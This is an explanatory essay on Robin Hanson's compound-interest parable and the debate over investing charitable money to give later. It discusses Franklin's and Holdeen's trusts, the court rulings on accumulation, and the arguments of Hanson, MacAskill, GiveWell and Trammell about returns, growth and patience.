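# Robin Hanson's "Parable of the Multiplier Hole" and the case for giving later

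## What does the parable say, and has anyone done what it describes?

The *Parable of the Multiplier Hole* is a short post by the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about the systematic mistakes people make. Several authors shared the blog until 2009, and Hanson has run it largely alone since then. His biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists a professorship at George Mason University and a past association with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The parable compares compound interest to a hole in space that multiplies whatever anyone throws into it. Hanson probably wrote it around March 2010, since a sequel from September 2011 places it eighteen months earlier. Readers often take it as an argument for giving later, which means investing money meant for charity and donating the proceeds after years or centuries, or at death.

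The real return, r, is the yearly gain on an investment after inflation. If the owner reinvests each year's gain, the next year's gain comes on a larger sum, and after t years the investment has grown by a multiplier of F = (1 + r)^t. At a real return of 2%, the multiplier is about 2 after 35 years, 7 after a century and 52 after two centuries.

### The hole and its variations

Hanson asks the reader to imagine a hole through which we and the people of another Earth can see each other. They are recognisably like us, though different in many ways. Small items can pass from our side to theirs, but humans cannot, and nothing comes back. For every object that goes in, F identical objects come out, and Hanson sets F at a million, so one gold coin becomes a million.

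Hanson asks how tempted you would be to toss in food, or anything else useful, when you give up a millionth of what the people on the other side gain. He then asks what multiplier, F, would leave you indifferent between tossing and not tossing, which measures how much you care about them. Someone who would toss a coin at an F of 101 but not at 99 values a coin in a stranger's hand at about a hundredth of a coin in their own. Someone who keeps the coin even at an F of a million values a stranger's coin at less than a millionth of their own, which is hard to tell apart from not caring at all.

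Hanson then varies the set-up in several ways and invites readers to combine the variations. He says the hole stands for interest but doesn't explain the individual variations, so the meanings given for them below are interpretations.

The gift might go to a random person, roughly as it would if a donor left money to whoever is alive in 2300. Or a government on the other side might control the hole and receive everything, much as a future state, court or board of trustees would hold a fund after its founder's death. A donor who distrusts such bodies will want a larger F. Or the giver might choose recipients by simple labels like "poor" or "smart", as wills and trust deeds do, often about as coarsely.

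In Hanson's parable, people on our side can also help in other ways, such as by studying a problem on the other side and sending over a report with solutions. Multiplying the report adds nothing, because a million copies help no more than one. The report seems to stand for research and advice, which we can also leave to the future but which earn no interest.

In another version the hole works only one time in a thousand, but when it works it delivers 1,000 × F items. The average is the same, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion coins is worth a million coins in expectation. A giver who cares only about expected amounts should be as willing to give as before, but one who wants to be sure of helping somebody will hold back. The closest parallel in long-term giving is the hazard rate, the yearly chance that a fund fails or that someone seizes it or diverts it from its purpose. At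 1% a year, about one fund in a thousand survives 700 years. Hanson's version is more favorable than the real case, because surviving funds are not guaranteed a thousandfold bonus.

Finally, the giver may be unable to see through the hole and have only good theoretical reasons to think that people like us are on the other side, though they can still see us. Anyone who gives to the distant future is in this position, because later generations can read our records but we can only infer that they will exist.

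How long would interest take to do what the hole does at once? It depends heavily on r.

| Multiplier F | Years at a real return of 2% | Years at a real return of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 233 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 349 | 142 |
| 1,000,000 | 698 | 283 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,046 | 425 |

So, by Hanson's analogy, anyone who would toss the coin at an F of 100 has a reason to leave money for people living a century or two from now.

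Hanson closes by asking why Benjamin Franklin, who did leave such money, had found no imitators, and whether nobody cares to help distant people through interest. In the parable, the alternative to tossing the coin is keeping it, so he is comparing the giver's own consumption with the needs of strangers, not giving now with giving later. A donor who has already decided to give the coin away still has to choose when, because a poor person alive today would also gain much more from it than a rich giver loses. Commenters soon argued over whether saved money could do more good than a gift to an efficient charity today. Hanson has claimed elsewhere that later giving does more good, but that claim needs premises the parable does not supply.

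### Franklin's bequests

The one real case in the parable began with a French author's satire, written in the 1780s, on Franklin's *Poor Richard's Almanack* and American optimism. In it, a character called Fortunate Richard leaves money in his will to grow for 500 years before it goes to charity. Hanson dates the satire to 1785 and does not name its author. *Investing to Give*, SjirH's research summary for the donors' organisation Founders Pledge, dates it to 1784 and attributes it to the mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour. Franklin thanked him for the suggestion and acted on it.

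When Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000, then about $4,550, to each of Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money to apprentices starting businesses and reinvest the interest for 100 years. They were then to spend part of the fund on public works and let the rest grow for another century, when Franklin expected it to reach £4,061,000. In 1891 the two funds together held $572,000, according to a history of trusts excerpted in *Of Compound Interest And Immortality* (2011). In 1990 Boston's fund held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2.3 million.

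Hanson calculates that, after inflation, this is a multiplier of 76 for Boston and 35 for Philadelphia, or real returns of 2.2% and 1.8% a year. His arithmetic is right, but the formula F = (1 + r)^t applies only to a fund that nobody touches for the whole period. The legal scholar Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, notes that Franklin told the cities to spend most of the principal after the first 100 years. Franklin's own forecast of £4,061,000 after 200 years suggests how much he meant. At a steady 5%, £1,000 left alone for that long becomes £17.3 million, so reaching his figure requires withdrawing a little over three quarters of the fund at the half-way point. If the cities really withdrew that share (they may not have), a pound left in throughout would have grown about 320-fold in Boston and 150-fold in Philadelphia, for real returns of 2.9% and 2.5%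 a year. These figures also leave out the good that the loans did for the apprentices.

A different price index, however, makes the multipliers much smaller. Hanson's multipliers imply that £1,000 in 1790 was worth about $66,000 in 1990 dollars. A commenter under the parable objected that consumer prices are a poor guide over two centuries, and that measured by unskilled workers' wages, the same £1,000 comes to over $2 million. Dividing the 1990 balances by $2 million gives multipliers of 2.5 for Boston and 1.15 for Philadelphia, which means Philadelphia's fund could hire only slightly more unskilled labour in 1990 than in 1790.

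That is probably too harsh, since the commenter seems to have used dollars of about 2010, and wages had risen a good deal since 1990. Halving the $2 million to roughly allow for this gives multipliers of 5 and 2.3, or 0.8% and 0.4% a year. If we also add back the three quarters withdrawn at the half-way point, the returns measured in labour are roughly 1.5% and 1.1% a year. Judging by these crude numbers, Franklin's money gained on wages only slowly. Wages are the better measure for a gift of nursing or teaching, while consumer prices are better for a gift of blankets. The commenter went further, concluding that Franklin might have done more good by spending £1,000 on the poor of his own time than anyone could do with the millions that the fund eventually paid out.

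### The imitators, and the courts

In the sequel, *Let Us Give To Future*, Hanson answers his question about copy-cats. He thanks the writer Gwern for pointing him to several, "mostly failures", and quotes at length from a magazine history of them.

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant, died in 1797 with a fortune of about £600,000. His will directed trustees to reinvest the income from most of it during the lives of nine male descendants and then give everything to the oldest male descendant. Forecasters expected the fund to grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million. The family sued and lost, first before the Lord Chancellor in 1799 and then in the House of Lords in 1805. In 1800, between the two judgments, Parliament limited such accumulation to short periods, such as 21 years from the death of the person who set up the trust. (The history that Hanson quotes puts this law at the end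 of the litigation in 1859, but Sitkoff's dates put it near the beginning.) When the last of the nine died in 1856, the trust held less than £1 million, a gain of under 0.9% a year before inflation.

Much of Thellusson's money went on lawyers' fees. Sitkoff adds that court supervision was costly, and that until recently the law encouraged trustees to invest in mortgages and bonds. He also argues that such a trust can amass disproportionate wealth only if it outperforms all other investments, which hardly any portfolio can do. This last point seems wrong, because a fund that reinvests everything grows faster than the wealth of owners who spend part of their income, even when both earn the same return. These trusts were held back because they earned less than the going return or paid much of it away.

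Unlike Thellusson, who wanted to enrich his family, Jonathan Holdeen had a public purpose. Holdeen, a New York lawyer impressed by Franklin's results, put $2.8 million from 1936 onward into trusts that were to last 500 or 1,000 years and benefit the Unitarian Church, Hartwick College, the state of Pennsylvania and others. In *Trust of Holdeen*, Justice Roberts (1979) explains that the idea behind the Pennsylvania trusts was that governments would one day fund themselves from the income of such trusts and stop levying taxes. A 1945 deed required the trustees to pay the Unitarians one five-hundredth of the income in the first year, two five-hundredths in the second and so on, and to reinvest the rest until 2444, when Pennsylvania would receive the whole sum.

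Economists who testified in 1977 predicted that the trusts would end up owning the world. Holdeen's sliding scale makes that less likely. At a real return of 2%, the principal would grow about 140-fold over the 500 years under the sliding scale, compared with almost 20,000-fold under full reinvestment. At 5%, however, it would grow roughly 200,000-fold even with the sliding scale.

The Pennsylvania courts stopped the experiment anyway. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1964) had already held that a charity may accumulate income only for as long as is reasonable given its purpose, in the case of a man who wanted his estate to build up over 400 years for the Masonic homes at Elizabethtown. In 1979 the same court agreed that 500 and 1,000 years were unreasonable. Nobody in the case defended the full terms. Even the trustees, Holdeen's son and daughter, asked the court "to prune his scheme,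 not to uproot it". By then the Pennsylvania trusts held more than $12 million by one estimate. The accumulated income went to the Unitarians, because Holdeen had named them to receive whatever the trustees could not lawfully keep. The trusts still exist but pay out their income every year.

Smaller schemes have lasted their full term. The suffragette Anna C. Mott left $1,000 in a hundred-year account that paid Toledo, Ohio, $215,000 in 2002, a gain of about 5.5% a year before inflation.

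Hanson concludes from these cases that "many are willing to donate to distant future folks" but that the law prevents them. A few eccentrics over two centuries are weak evidence that many are willing. The law did prevent Holdeen, and anyone in England who hoped to copy Thellusson. But Franklin's and Mott's funds ran to term, and American charities could accumulate income for any period a court would call reasonable, so donors could have set up many more hundred-year funds than they seem to have.

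With private trusts, by comparison, legal permission alone brought in very little money. *From Here to Eternity* (2011), a law article that opposes perpetual trusts, notes that Wisconsin, South Dakota and Idaho already allowed them before 1986, but that people had little incentive and probably little desire to create one. They became popular after Congress passed a tax in 1986 that such trusts help wealthy families avoid. By Sitkoff's count, roughly $100 billion had moved by 2003 into the states that had abolished their limits on how long a trust can last.

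Many donors do give to the future in a milder form. The political philosopher Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, reports that the United States had nearly 93,000 private foundations in 2011, with assets of $641 billion. Most of them have no end date, but they make grants as they go and so give up most of the multiplier.

### If the law allowed it

Hanson predicts four effects if courts let such funds grow. First, the share of world income that people save would rise, slowly at first, until savings became so large that further investment brought diminishing returns. Second, the world would consume a little less in the early years and more later, and the beneficiaries of a fund would consume more when it paid out, as would thieves if they robbed it. Third, interest rates would fall as investment took up a large part of world income, and markets would give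 more weight to the distant consequences of what people do now. Fourth, some people would change their behaviour to meet the conditions that donors had set.

Hanson thinks these changes would be good overall, especially since he expects many people in the future to be in need. Donors would get to do what they want with their own resources. Policy-makers already complain that people save too little and that interest rates are too high. The beneficiaries would mostly consume things that would not exist without the donation, so others would have little reason to complain. In a later post, *Ancestor Worship is Efficient*, Hanson goes further, describing the refusal to enforce very long trusts as a ban on deals that would leave both the dead and their descendants better off.

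The analogy depends on whether saving really produces extra goods, which in the parable come out of the hole from nowhere. Commenters pointed out that money in an account is only a claim on what other people produce, and that holding it moves no food or tools into the future. Hanson's answer has to be that saving pays for machines, buildings and other capital, which then produce more. One commenter doubted even this, arguing that technology limits production much more than capital does. If that is right, a large wave of saving would mostly push down the return. Hanson's own prediction about interest rates also implies a falling return, which means that F shrinks as people throw more into the hole. A single donor can ignore this effect, but a society deciding whether to permit such trusts has to take it into account.

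The economist Tyler Cowen questioned the fear of domination from another side. In *The magic of compound interest?* (2011), the post to which the sequel responds, Cowen noted that the real return may or may not exceed the growth rate, g, of the economy. A trust could therefore be enormous in the 29th century and still small beside the economy of its day. The exception is a world with a serious risk of catastrophe, where investors demand a higher return to compensate, and long-term savers end up very rich if the world survives. (This is close to Hanson's hole that works one time in a thousand and then pays a thousand times over.)

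Hanson replied that returns have consistently exceeded growth. That may be true of investments in general, but a trust grows only by what is left after fees, lawsuits and payouts. Franklin's trust did not keep up with economic growth. By the same commenter's reckoning, £1,000 in 1790 was as large a share of the American economy as $380 million is today, and Boston ended with $5 million.

The oldest objection concerns the rights of the living rather than rates of return. In 1789, a year before Franklin's death, Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they have the use of it, and that the dead have no rights over it. Lechterman finds two complaints in the letter. The first, about property, is that people have an interest in inheriting resources without conditions. The second, about self-government, is that we put up with our neighbours'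 charitable projects partly because they have to put up with ours, whereas the dead shape our public life without having to put up with anything from us.

Hanson replies that we evolved to resist domination by living rivals, and that this instinct makes little sense against long-dead donors who act only through open and largely altruistic instructions. Together with his point that the goods would not otherwise exist, this partly answers the complaint about property. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint about self-government, because Hanson himself expects people to rearrange their lives to satisfy donors' conditions. It also does not address the needs of people who live during the decades or centuries of waiting. American courts gave weight to this delay. According to the standard treatise that Justice Roberts cites, locking up a charity's money for too long without putting it to good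 use is contrary to public policy.

Lechterman agrees with Jefferson only in part. He argues that control by the dead is objectionable to the extent that people cannot judge conditions far in the future, and that the law should stop the dead from binding later generations based on beliefs that have turned out false. By that test, the terms of a gift matter more than the length of the wait. Holdeen assumed that Pennsylvania in 2444 would still want an endowment in place of taxes, whereas a donor who just names the poor as recipients and leaves the rest to trustees alive at the time has to assume very little about the future.

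## Does a positive interest rate make later giving better?

A donor who gives before dying doesn't need a trust, a court, or anyone to carry out instructions afterwards. Hanson fell back on this simpler version of his case in April 2013, at an event with Elie Hassenfeld of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Speaking at the Faculty Club in Berkeley, California, Hanson told the audience to invest the money they meant for charity and donate it near the end of their lives. Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended, reported in *Investment and Inefficient Charity* on the blog *Slate Star Codex* that this was among the most disputed claims Hanson made that evening.

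By Alexander's account, Hanson's reason was that the real return on investment had exceeded economic growth for 3,000 years. A gift made today grows with the economy, he argued, while invested money grows at the higher rate. In *If More Now, Less Later*, a follow-up on *Overcoming Bias*, he withdrew part of this. Franklin's trust had distracted people from a point that needs only a lifetime of saving, and waiting past death brings tax problems and makes it harder to control how others spend the money. He also gave up the condition that returns must exceed growth. If the need for charity stays as strong as it is today, he now thought, a positive return is enough. (He means the average return on investments. One reader pointed out that government bonds were then paying less than inflation.)

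Hanson still likes longer waits. In an interview, *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), he called waiting until you are older "the easier argument to make", but added that money growing at 5% a year multiplies a thousandfold in 130 years. The true figure is closer to 570-fold, because money at 5% takes about 14 years to double, and he assumed 13.

### The argument from savers

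Hanson's reason for dropping the growth condition starts with people who save for themselves. Spending $100 may help someone in later years as well as now, for example if they spend it on medicine or on learning a skill. If they save it instead, they give up the benefit this year. That makes sense only if they expect the savings to help them more in later years than spending it would have, since otherwise they lose both now and later. The same goes for people who could borrow another $100 and decide not to.

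Hanson then applies this to people who receive charity. If they save at all, or could borrow more than they do, then by their own judgment a donor does more for their future by investing the $100 and giving them the proceeds later than by giving them the money now. So donors face a trade-off between helping now and helping later. If need is equal at both dates and the return is positive, the later gift buys more help.

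He draws more from this than it will bear. A saver's last dollar does more for the future than spending it would, but spending also does something for the present, and the saver has weighed the two together. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked the obvious question: if recipients decide sensibly how much to save, why not give them the money now and let them choose? Those who would rather have it later can bank it. For waiting to gain anything, the donor must earn a better return than the recipients can, or care more about their later years than they do themselves, or mean to help different people later. (Differences in patience are central to Philip Trammell's work on the subject.)

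Hanson's claim also covers only help that recipients could have bought for themselves if they had had the money. That excludes a lot of help, such as vaccinating babies, who cannot save, borrow or buy a vaccine themselves.

The exception he makes for people who save nothing and borrow all they can may matter even more. It should apply whenever recipients can earn more on the money than the donor can, even if they save a little. Read strictly, it might cover few of the very poor, since a family that keeps a goat or a sack of seed is saving something. The philosopher William MacAskill's *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019) cites estimates that poor recipients earn yearly returns of 30–39% on unconditional cash and 7–48% on an iron roof. People who could borrow at 10% would soon make an investment that returned 30%, so the estimates suggest that many of them cannot borrow. Another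 of Hanson's readers also had the impression that people who receive charity seldom have ready money. Someone in that position would turn $100 now into $130 next year, while a donor who waited would have $105 to give. The argument from savers therefore fails for many of the people donors most want to help.

Hanson partly concedes this. He says that if a recipient is borrowing at a higher rate than the donor can earn, the donor may want to help now, or offer a loan that benefits them both. But if other people will be in a similar position later, he thinks waiting still does more good. He may be right, but his conclusion then depends entirely on the forecast that people will be equally in need later, and the behaviour of savers gives it no further support.

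### What rising incomes do to the sum

The forecast matters because an extra dollar does less for people who are less poor. Economists use a number called eta (η) to describe how much less. To someone with income c, an extra dollar is worth 1/c^η. Doubling a person's income therefore halves the value of an extra dollar to them if η = 1 (logarithmic utility) and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

Suppose the recipients' incomes grow at a yearly rate g. A dollar invested for t years becomes (1 + r)^t dollars. Over the same period the recipients' incomes grow by a factor of (1 + g)^t, so each dollar does only 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) as much good as it would today. Multiplying the two gives the good that the later gift does, relative to giving now:

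[(1 + r) / (1 + g)^η]^t

Waiting does more good when the part in square brackets is greater than one. For small rates, this is approximately r > ηg. Hanson assumes that need stays equally strong, which means g = 0. The condition is then r > 0, so he is right under that assumption. When η = 1, the condition becomes r > g. This looks like his older rule, but he derived that rule differently and used the growth rate of the whole economy.

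*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a post on an effective altruism forum, sets r at 5.2%, which is the economists Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's estimate of the yearly real return on world shares over 125 years. It sets g at 2.62%, the yearly growth over 35 years in the income at the world's 10th percentile, from World Bank data. The table shows how much good a dollar does after 50 years as a multiple of the good it does today, with a second column for a return one percentage point lower.

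| Recipients' incomes and η | r = 5.2% | r = 4.2% |
|---|---|---|
| No growth (Hanson's proviso) | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| g = 2.62%, η = 1 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| g = 2.62%, η = 1.59 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| g = 2.62%, η = 2 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The post originally used η = 1. Its author later noticed that GiveWell sometimes uses 1.59, which reduces the gain from 3.5 times to 1.6 times. A return one percentage point lower would then eliminate the remaining gain. The return could easily be that much lower, since the 5.2% figure doesn't account for fees or taxes, and a 1% yearly chance of losing the money has about the same effect.

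The growth figure could be too high or too low. It covers a much shorter period than the returns figure, and China and India grew unusually fast during that period, so it may overstate how quickly people who are still poor will get richer. MacAskill points out that income per head in Niger, Liberia and the Central African Republic had not risen since 1980. He also notes that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from 1.9 billion to 1 billion in about two decades. A donor who can always find somebody as poor as today's poorest can treat g as zero. A single fund could probably do that for a good while, since there are a billion people to choose from, provided it can reach them.

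The formula implies that if waiting a year beats giving now, it will beat giving next year as well, and so on for ever. A commenter on GiveWell's blog identified this as the Keeler–Cretin paradox, a known puzzle about health spending. Hanson's advice to give before dying sets a deadline but does not establish why that is the right moment. One possible resolution is that a fund may grow so large that its gifts make recipients noticeably richer, so that each further dollar does less.

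### Will returns stay above growth?

In *What Rate of Return Should You Expect?* (2013), Jeff Kaufman noticed people estimating the real return at anywhere from 2% to 8% in a single day of discussion just after the Berkeley event. Over 40 years, a 2% return multiplies money by 2.2, while an 8% return multiplies it by 22. He found that many of the higher figures on personal finance sites ignore inflation or come from favourable choices of years.

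Hanson's 3,000-year record of returns above economic growth is weaker evidence than it seems. For most of that time the world economy hardly grew, so almost any positive return would have exceeded its growth. No fortune kept outgrowing the economy for the whole period, since a lead of one percentage point a year would have multiplied its share of the economy about nine trillion times. Owners spend their gains, divide them among heirs or lose them in wars.

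Cowen noted in 2011 that returns need not exceed growth, but he did not repeat the point in 2013 when he quoted Alexander's report on Marginal Revolution. In a 2018 review of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, Hanson still held that returns typically exceed growth, and he again predicted that very large funds would eventually push returns down. Someone saving over one lifetime is more likely to be hurt by a long slump in share prices than by that effect.

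### Aid that earns interest

The calculation so far includes growth in the donor's money but not in the benefits of the gift after it arrives. Hassenfeld and his GiveWell colleague Holden Karnofsky objected that aid grows too, because people who are healthier or better schooled produce more and help others. Karnofsky (2011), in *Give now or give later?*, guessed that this "interest rate on empowering people" is higher than the rate savers earn. He reasoned that saving and donating both give somebody resources today that can produce more tomorrow, but savers get paid for this and donors do not, so more of the good uses for donations probably go unfunded. The high returns on cash transfers fit his guess well.

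Paul Christiano, who organised the Berkeley talk, and MacAskill both answer that the high returns don't last. An investor can reinvest each year's gain in whatever pays best, but a family with a new roof spends much of its gain on ordinary things, as do the people it buys from. The benefit spreads out until it grows only as fast as the world economy, which MacAskill puts at about 2.25% a year. On this view, the high early returns are a one-off multiplier, which a donor who waits will also get, on a larger sum.

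Suppose a $100 gift grows by 30% a year for five years and by 2.25% a year after that. If the donor gives today, the gift is worth about $1,010 in 50 years. If the donor invests the $100 at 5% for ten years and then gives it, the gift is worth about $1,320 at that same date. Under Christiano's rule, the donor should give now only if the multiplier is shrinking each year by more than the gap between investment returns and world growth (2.75 percentage points in this example).

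Comparing the two gifts only at year 50 favors the delayed one, though, because it leaves out the decade in which the early gift was already helping people. A commenter on *Giving Now Currently Seems to Beat Giving Later*, a reply to Hanson, made this point about permanent improvements, which should be judged by their total benefit over time. If each year's benefit is proportional to the gift's share of the world economy, which is roughly what logarithmic utility implies, the delayed gift in the example takes about 45 years from today to match the early gift's total benefit. Christiano's answer works for donors who expect the effects of their gifts to last longer than that, but it is much weaker for a gift whose effects fade within a generation.

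The reply itself depends instead on spending money to find new donors. In its example, $10,000 recruits one person who will give $5,000 a year for life. Someone who invests $5,000 a year at 5% for 70 years can then recruit 320 people. Someone who starts recruiting at once, and whose recruits do the same, ends up on paper with 17 billion recruits, about twice the number of people alive. The author knows this is absurd and expects recruitment to get harder soon. But Christiano's answer doesn't apply, because the gains go to people who put them back into the same work. MacAskill also allows this exception. Giving What We Can, a group he co-founded that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income, put its lowest estimate at $6 raised for every $1 it received. But as he says, other donors will want to fund anything that good, and these opportunities may become fully funded. A donor can also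 spend a little on recruitment now and keep the rest for later.

### Borrowing to give, and wanting to be seen to give

If aid compounded at 20% or 30%, even giving as you earn would be too slow. A commenter told Karnofsky that by his logic he should take out a massive loan, donate it all and repay it with the money he would otherwise have given later. Another replied that people usually pay more interest on loans than they earn on savings. If aid earns more than a savings account pays but less than a loan costs, the best course is to give everything you have and borrow nothing. Karnofsky answered that he gives regularly because it helps him learn how to give well.

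MacAskill thinks the comparison shows that people's judgements about what is reasonable are inconsistent. Most of us would call it fanatical to borrow money to give away, and odd to save for decades before giving. Yet governments borrow to pay for social programmes, and hardly anyone thinks Harvard should spend its endowment over the next few decades. He suspects we just approve of whatever is usual. Borrowing to give has one advantage over planning to give later, because donors whose resolve might weaken have a selfish reason to repay a debt.

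Hanson gave the Berkeley audience a less flattering explanation, that people want the social rewards of having given, and a donor who waits until just before death misses them. Alexander distrusted the mathematics but admitted that this explanation fitted him. He recoiled from the idea of giving one lump sum at the end of his life, and felt that he needed to be a good person before then. In the 2018 interview with Wiblin, Hanson added that people form most of their relationships when young, which is when showing empathy is most useful to them.

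This may well be why so few donors wait, but it doesn't affect whether waiting does more good. Some reluctance is reasonable, because people who put off giving for 50 years may never do it. MacAskill's remedy is a donor-advised fund, an account in which donors irrevocably set money aside for charity and choose later where it goes.

### The best openings may close

Hassenfeld also argued at Berkeley that the world is improving so fast that donors are running out of ways to do good. In the 1960s the best buy was childhood vaccination. By 2013 about 80% of children had their vaccines, and most of the rest lived in places that were hard to reach. Adding iodine to salt was another bargain, until health workers found most of the areas that lacked iodine and corrected the deficiency.

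Hanson accepts that a donor who expects worthy recipients to run out quickly has a good reason to give now. But he argues that people who think global warming will soon make the world a hell can't consistently believe that good causes are disappearing.

Alexander roughly estimated how fast giving opportunities would have to worsen to cancel the gain from waiting, using the example of a $10,000 gift to Ethiopia. If the gift grows at 5% a year, it adds about $115,000 after 50 years, which he rounds up to $150,000 because people enjoy some of the benefit along the way. Invested at 7%, the same money becomes about $300,000. Charity would therefore have to lose half its effectiveness in 50 years to cancel the gain, which he thought was a high bar. But that is a loss of only 1.4% a year, which looks low beside Hassenfeld's examples. The gain also depends on the 7% return. At 5%, the invested money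 would grow to only about $115,000, less than the $150,000 he credits to giving now.

Smallpox eradication shows how steep the decline can be. MacAskill puts its cost at $1.6 billion in today's money, or about $27 per life saved even on the lower estimate of 60 million lives. When he wrote, some four decades later, malaria nets were saving a life for about $3,500, roughly 130 times as much. No ordinary investment would have grown that much in that time. But this compares what a donor could reliably buy in 2019 with one of the best bargains in history, which an ordinary donor in 1970 would not have known to pick.

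New giving opportunities also appear over time. In the comments on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, its author notes that in 2015 GiveWell had three charities that it rated at five to ten times as effective as handing out cash. By 2018 it had seven, rated at five to fifteen times as effective. Three years is too short to show much, as another commenter objected, and some of the change may reflect better searching by GiveWell.

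MacAskill calls one strategy for this situation "watch then pounce". In his example, the best opening today does one unit of good per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a new opening will appear that does two units, and if none does, the good done by the best available opening falls by 20%. After seven years, there is a 52% chance that a new opening has appeared, so waiting does 1.04 units of good per dollar on average, slightly more than giving at once. MacAskill counts nothing for the case where no new opening appears, although the donor could still give to the best one left. If that is included, waiting does more good on average after five years, and interest would shorten the time further. The 10% is only an illustration, and MacAskill guesses that growing wealth closes good openings faster than new technology creates them.

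## What does Philip Trammell's argument add?

Recipients who save sensibly can provide for their own later years, so a donor who waits needs some advantage over them. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, bases the case for giving later on one such advantage, patience. He first made the argument in a 2018 forum post and developed it in a long paper, *Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World*. Inside Philanthropy (2021) summarized the paper as claiming that philanthropists can do more good by investing for future spending.

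Pure time preference means valuing welfare less only because it comes later. Someone has it if they are sure they will be alive next year but would still accept two hours of pain then to avoid one hour today. It differs from valuing a later dollar less because you expect to be richer and get less use from it, or because you fear it will never arrive. Most economists assume that people have some pure time preference, but Trammell's patient donor has none.

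### Impatience and the interest rate

In *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference"), Trammell (2018) starts with investors who earn 7% a year. At the margin, they don't mind whether they have a dollar today or $1.07 next year. If they were perfectly patient, they would expect a unit of welfare to cost 7% more next year. But if they discount next year's welfare by 2% just because it is later, they expect its cost to rise by only 5%, and impatience accounts for the rest of the return. A donor without that impatience can invest at 7% and do about 2% more good by giving next year.

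Waiting increases the good a donor does by much less than it increases the money. Over a century, a fund earning 7% a year grows 868-fold, but if the cost of a given improvement in welfare rises 5% a year, it grows 132-fold, so the donor does 6.6 times as much good as by giving now. The 2% difference between these rates is Trammell's example, not a measurement.

The cost of welfare rises because people get richer. If investors' incomes grow at a rate g, it rises by about ηg a year, and the return that leaves them indifferent is

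r = investors' pure time preference + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey formula. Giving later does more good than giving now if r > ηg, and the formula implies that this holds if investors are impatient. That gives donors a reason to expect it to hold. Without the formula, they would have to rely on a forecast of markets and incomes.

But it holds for the incomes of people who invest, and donors usually want to help people who are much poorer. Trammell accepts that the cost of helping the world's poorest may be rising by more than 7% a year, in which case a donor should give now rather than next year. But he argues that this cannot last. A donor can always fall back on giving money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves, and the cost of helping them rises by only 5% a year. If the best charity's costs kept rising faster than that, it would eventually do less good per dollar than the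 fallback, and would no longer be the best. Suppose the best charity does 100 times as much good per dollar as the fallback today. Even if that lead disappears, a donor who invests at 7% can do more good after 244 years than by giving to the best charity now.

Trammell gave a similar example in an interview (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*). He supposed that poor countries catch up completely, so that a donor 279 years from now can only give to typical investors in rich countries. If incomes grow by 2% a year, those investors will be 250 times richer than today's. But a fund growing by 4.4% a year will be 165,000 times larger, and by his calculation the gift will do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest now. Trammell doesn't recommend this, and uses the example only to set an upper limit on how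 long waiting could remain worse than giving now.

The example assumes that an extra dollar still does very rich people some good, and that a benefit to a poor person counts for no more than an equal benefit to a rich one. The date is also very sensitive to η. If investors in rich countries are now 60 times as rich as the world's poorest, the wait is about 176 years at η = 1, 460 years at η = 1.5 and 2,400 years at η = 2. At η = 2, rising incomes offset 4 percentage points of the 4.4% return, leaving only 0.4 points to attribute to impatience.

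Trammell limits the 2018 argument to donors who plan to raise welfare around the time they spend their money. It doesn't cover research or work to prevent human extinction, where the benefits may come long after the spending.

### How much should a donor spend each year?

Trammell's argument also runs into the Keeler–Cretin paradox, since it seems to imply that a donor should never give. He answers that the opportunity to make investments grow faster than the cost of welfare must end at some point. It may end because a government is about to seize the fund, or because people become so rich, and the fund so large, that good investments run out. If the only limit is that the world will end, the best plan is to invest until the last day and then give everything away at once.

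A fund that is large relative to its cause reaches its limit sooner, because each extra dollar it spends in a year does less good than the one before. It should therefore spread its spending over many years. Michael Dickens, in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020), gives a rule for how fast to spend, crediting the original result to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928 and this version to Trammell:

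share of the fund spent per year = (rη − r + δ) / η

Here η measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as yearly spending on the cause rises, and δ is the donor's discount rate. The rule follows from requiring the last dollar spent each year to do equal good after discounting. A dollar held back for a year grows by r, but the good it does is discounted by δ. To offset the net gain, spending must grow by (r − δ)/η a year. The fund must grow at the same rate, so the donor can spend the rest of the return, r − (r − δ)/η, which is the formula above.

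| η | δ | Share spent per year at r = 5% | Yearly growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | Spending never starts |

The problem of never giving comes up again in the last row. But even a perfectly patient donor should not set δ to zero, because the fund may not survive and there may be nobody left to help. In the interview, Trammell adds up the yearly chances that humans go extinct, that the fund is seized and that it drifts from its purpose, and uses the total as the discount rate. At η = 1, the donor should spend that share of the fund each year, whatever return it earns. He roughly estimated that effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, were giving away about 5% a year of their combined assets, including the present value of their future donations.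 That would be the right rate if δ were 5%, but he thought that value of δ was a little high.

### When other people pay too

Most donors support causes that other people also fund. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who support the same public good but differ in patience. A public good here means anything they all value no matter who pays for it, such as research on a disease. Each funder starts with a fixed sum and chooses when to spend it. The more they spend together in a year, the less good an extra dollar does that year.

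In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient funder pays for everything later. The patient funder thinks the early years already get too much money, so its best strategy is to invest everything until the impatient funder runs out. This gives the impatient funder what Trammell calls a first-mover advantage. It can predict that the patient funder will pay for the later years, so it spends even faster than it would alone.

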